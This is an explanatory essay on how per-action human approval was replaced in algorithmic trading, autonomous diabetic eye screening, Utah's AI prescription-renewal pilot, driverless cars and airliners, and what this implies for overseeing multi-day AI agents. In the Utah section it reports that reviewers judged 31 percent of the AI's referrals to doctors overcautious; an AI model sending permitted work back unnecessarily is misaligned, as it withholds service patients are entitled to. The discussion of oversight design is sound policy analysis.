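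People could not have approved each order, because the router sent nearly 1,500 a second. Human monitoring also failed. Investment Executive reports that Knight did not act on automated email alerts that the faulty code had generated before the market opened. Staff then looked for the fault while the orders continued, and one attempted fix made the problem worse. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* says that Knight's risk-monitoring tool wasn't linked to its order entry, so the orders didn't stop when the firm passed its capital limit. If the losses built up evenly, Knight lost about $10 million a minute, and an automatic stop after two minutes would have saved it roughly $440 million.

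However, human approval before launch could have helped. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second engineer to check new code on the router before it went live. Such a check delays the start of a run without interrupting it.

Knight bore its own trading losses and paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC enforced the automatic limits and did not respond by making people approve orders again.

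Since January 2018, the EU has required firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch, a way to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. Their staff must also monitor the algorithms in real time during trading. An algorithm can therefore trade all day without anyone approving each order, as long as staff supervise it. *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI*, a 2021 article, calls kill switches for AI necessary but far from sufficient. Knight is a good example of why, since its staff took 45 minutes to stop a router that was losing money.

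### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. Finding the damage used to require an eye specialist to examine the patient or a trained reader to study photographs. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a device that screens for the damage without requiring a clinician to interpret the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist.

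The evidence came from a trial reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). It enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease at ten primary care sites. Existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers took wider and more detailed images of the same patients, which a specialist reading centre used to determine who had more than mild disease. Abràmoff invented the device and founded the company that makes it, but the company had locked the software before the trial began and had discussed the targets with the FDA.

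| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: the share of people with the disease that the device flags | Over 85% | 87.2% |
| Specificity: the share of people without it that the device clears | Over 82.5% | 90.7% |

Among the 819 people with complete results, the device found 173 of the 198 who had the disease and missed 25. It caught every case of the most severe form. It also flagged 65 people who didn't have the disease, so about 27 percent of its referrals were unnecessary. A false alarm is fairly harmless because a specialist sees the patient before any treatment. Only the patients the device refers get this human review.

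The FDA authorised the device without requiring it to be perfect. In earlier studies, eye doctors who examined patients directly found between 33 and 73 percent of cases by the same standard, and fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye exams as often as they should. The alternative to the device was therefore often a less accurate exam or none at all. The authorisation covers only adults of 22 and over without a previous diagnosis, and the device doesn't screen for other eye diseases. In the trial, six of the 11 people with a possible sign of glaucoma got no referral.

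Responsibility for the device's performance moved from the doctor to the maker. In Robeznieks' *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*, Abràmoff argues that a family doctor who uses the device is outsourcing the decision, so the device's creator should be liable for how it performs. His company took that position early, and it later became American Medical Association policy. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, calls the manufacturer's contractual acceptance of liability "innovative but exceptional". In another review, *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, Abràmoff and colleagues hold the maker liable for an autonomous device used as its label directs, but say clinicians remain liable when they can evaluate the AI's output for themselves.

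Liability could even discourage people from overriding AI systems. In *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023) expect judges and juries to favour doctors who follow a rigorously validated system. They think the main danger for a doctor is harming a patient by disregarding a correct recommendation. Courts had not yet tested this view when they wrote.

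The first authorisation, for IDx-DR, took eight years. Later devices had an easier path because the FDA created a new category for this kind of software (*De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*). A second system, EyeArt, followed in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of another system in more than 1,200 patients. The delay before the first approval may therefore be a poor predictor of how fast an industry changes afterwards.

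### Prescription renewals in Utah

The eye device makes a diagnosis, but the law generally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. A 2024 law lets Utah's AI policy office waive such rules for a limited trial. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, whose AI began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression.

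A patient proves who she is and photographs her pill bottle. The AI checks her prescription records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. It can renew a prescription for up to 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. It passes complicated cases to a doctor.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how human review should decrease.

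| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Only phase one requires approval before each renewal. To end that requirement, the company must reach 250 patients and show consistent safety. Even if doctors found no serious error in 250 independent cases, the state could be 95 percent confident only that the true rate was below about 1.2 percent. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At a 1.2 percent error rate, 20,000 renewals would include about 240 serious errors. If the 1,000 reviews in phase two also found none, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24 percent, or 48 errors in 20,000 renewals.

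In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So for every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed about six that a doctor would not have. It sent the other 28 percent to a doctor. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that reviewers considered 69 percent of these referrals appropriate and 31 percent overcautious.

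After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no disagreement between the doctors and the AI rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". However, outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so the state has started an independent review. Automation bias could also have raised the agreement rate, because the doctors were judging decisions the AI had already made.

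In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. High agreement rates don't fully answer this objection, because a doctor who agrees with a renewal after reading the AI's notes may miss a need for a different drug that seeing the patient might reveal. The pilot partly addresses this by requiring patients to see a clinician at regular intervals.

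The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that none of the five AI specialists on the board overseeing the programme is a doctor.

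Better results might not satisfy every critic. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes a new American Medical Association policy that such tools should work only at the treating physician's direction. The policy is about who should practise medicine, and doctors have a financial interest in it. The same association accepted autonomous eye screening, perhaps because the device sends patients to specialists instead of replacing their prescriptions.

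The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for running and monitoring the system, and patients can still sue it. The state also promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. That reduces the risk that she is blamed for errors she had little control over, though it doesn't protect her from lawsuits.

The approval requirement was still in place in July, when Perrone reported that the company expected to drop it soon. By October, Utah had expanded the experiment to other companies and two health systems (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Utah therefore let an AI into a protected profession within a few months, but has been slower to let it act without approval.

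### Driverless cars

Removing a human driver is a larger change than removing a sign-off, because a driver does more than approve the car's actions. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* replaces the driver's legal role with a system of authorisations. Before authorising a vehicle, the government must decide that it can drive itself safely, which means at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Each authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself, so a company might get permission for motorways but not for city streets.

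Some authorised cars will still have a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where she could take control. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, she commits no offence. She loses this immunity if the car signals her to take over and she doesn't do so within the time allowed. She is still responsible for unpaid tolls and for where she leaves the car parked.

Other cars may travel empty only if a licensed operator oversees the journey. Anyone who uses such a car without that oversight can go to prison for two years, or for life if the car kills someone. The operator's duty is more like being on call for an AI agent than approving each of its actions.

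Each authorised vehicle also needs a company that is responsible for how it drives. Shoosmiths, a law firm, notes that a 2018 act had already made insurers compensate people injured by automated vehicles, so victims don't have to identify a software fault before they are paid. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a vehicle commits any traffic infraction, according to Taylor Wessing.

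Britain's law commissions began reviewing these questions in 2018, and the government aims for full implementation in 2027, nine years later, according to Carrilho on the website Net Zero Compare.

California moved earlier and in stages, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying the public. The state passed its first law on autonomous cars in 2012, and driverless taxis first carried paying passengers there in 2022. In October 2023, the state suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to ticket.

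Germany's 2021 law requires a human technical supervisor who can switch off a driverless car remotely and approve manoeuvres the car can't decide on by itself. The car needs approval only in unusual situations, much like an AI agent that asks for help when it reaches the limit of its permissions.

### Why airliners still have two pilots

Autopilots fly most of a typical airline route, and airliners have made automatic landings with passengers since the 1960s. American and European rules still require at least two pilots on large passenger jets. In 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency published a study of flights with only one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests. The study concluded that nobody could yet show that this was as safe as having both pilots on duty.

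Airline pilots don't approve each movement of the autopilot, but regulations require them to be present, to watch and to be able to take over. They check each other's work, and one can land the plane if the other falls ill. They also handle combinations of failures that the automation wasn't designed for. An accident can kill hundreds of people, so regulators want evidence about very rare events, which is hard to get.

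The second pilot also adds little to the cost of a flight. If she costs $150 an hour, she adds $3 per passenger to a three-hour flight with 150 passengers. Airlines would like to save that money, but passengers may be happy to pay it, and pilots' unions strongly oppose removing the second pilot.

Airliners still need human pilots, but the required cockpit crew has shrunk over the decades. Many older airliners also carried a flight engineer, who monitored the engines and other systems. New instruments automated much of that job, and in 1981 a US presidential task force found that aircraft designed for two pilots didn't need a third crew member for safety.

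If a similar rule covered AI agents, paying someone $60 an hour to watch a three-day run continuously would cost $4,320. If one person could watch 20 agents at once, the cost would fall to $216 per run. A duty to watch could therefore be less of a burden for companies running agents than for airlines, which can't share a pilot among 20 planes, but only if one person can follow that many agents.

### What replaced approval

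| Work | Human act | What replaced it | Main evidence | Who answers for harm | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Entering each order | Automatic limits, monitoring and a stop control | Little before the change | The trading firm | About two decades before the US limits |
| Eye screening | Reading each image | An authorised device | A trial with targets set in advance | The maker | Eight years |
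| Renewals in Utah | Authorising each renewal | Sampling, if the pilot reaches phase three | Doctors' agreement with the AI | Doctronic, under ordinary law | Unfinished |
| UK driverless cars | Driving | Authorisation, licensed operators and insurance | A government safety test | The authorised company, with insurers paying victims | Nine years, if on schedule |
| Airliners | Two pilots flying or monitoring | Nothing yet | No proof that one pilot is as safe | Mainly the airline | Unchanged since the 1980s |

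Where people no longer approve each action, a regulator or company usually assesses the system before it starts and limits what it may do. Logs help people investigate afterwards. Doctronic, for example, must record every decision point for others to review. Controls for stopping the system limit the damage, and a named company or its insurer pays for the harm. None of these safeguards requires a run to wait for a person.

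The evidence for this pattern is limited, because only trading and eye screening have fully moved away from human approval of each action. In trading, businesses removed people before regulators designed what would replace them. Utah still had its approval requirement in July, and Britain's scheme isn't fully in force. These are also prominent cases of automation, so regulators probably drop human requirements less often than the cases suggest. California, for instance, still requires insurers to use a clinician for every medical refusal, however accurate their software is.

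### How far the comparison holds for agents

The eye device answers one question, and experts can establish the right answer for each patient. An agent that reconciles a company's accounts for three days makes thousands of different decisions. The company could test the agent's invoice matching on last year's books, where the correct matches are known. Testing how the agent negotiates with an angry supplier would be much harder, because no two disputes are alike and people may disagree about the best reply.

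Agents also change too quickly for an eight-year approval. IDx-DR's maker locked its software before the trial, but an agent's vendor may replace the underlying model several times a year. A certificate for the old model would be weak evidence about the new one. The FDA partly addresses this by letting a maker describe planned changes in advance and agree on how to test them. Saenz and colleagues mention a draft version of this approach. It works best when the maker can say what will change, which it often can't do with a new general-purpose model.

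Hard limits transfer more easily to AI agents. A trading order has a price and a quantity, so software can check it against a fixed number. A company can likewise cap an agent's payments, deletions and emails. But these caps don't prevent every serious harm, because a single email within the cap can still insult a customer or reveal a trade secret.

Liability may be the biggest obstacle. The maker of the eye device could estimate its exposure because it knew roughly how often the device would miss the disease and what clinics would use it for. A vendor of general agents doesn't know whether a customer will ask an agent to reconcile a ledger or redesign a payment system. As long as vendors cap their liability, customers have a reason to keep their own approval steps even after a regulator stops requiring them.

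The precedents therefore support certifying parts of an agent's work more than certifying the whole agent. A regulator might allow automatic refunds below $50, or prescription renewals from a fixed list, once tests show they are safe enough. A multi-day run could then pause for approval only at uncertified steps. If the accounts agent can match invoices and pay known suppliers on its own but needs approval to pay a new one, it might stop once in three days. An agent with a more open-ended job, such as reorganising a company's suppliers, would reach far more untested steps.
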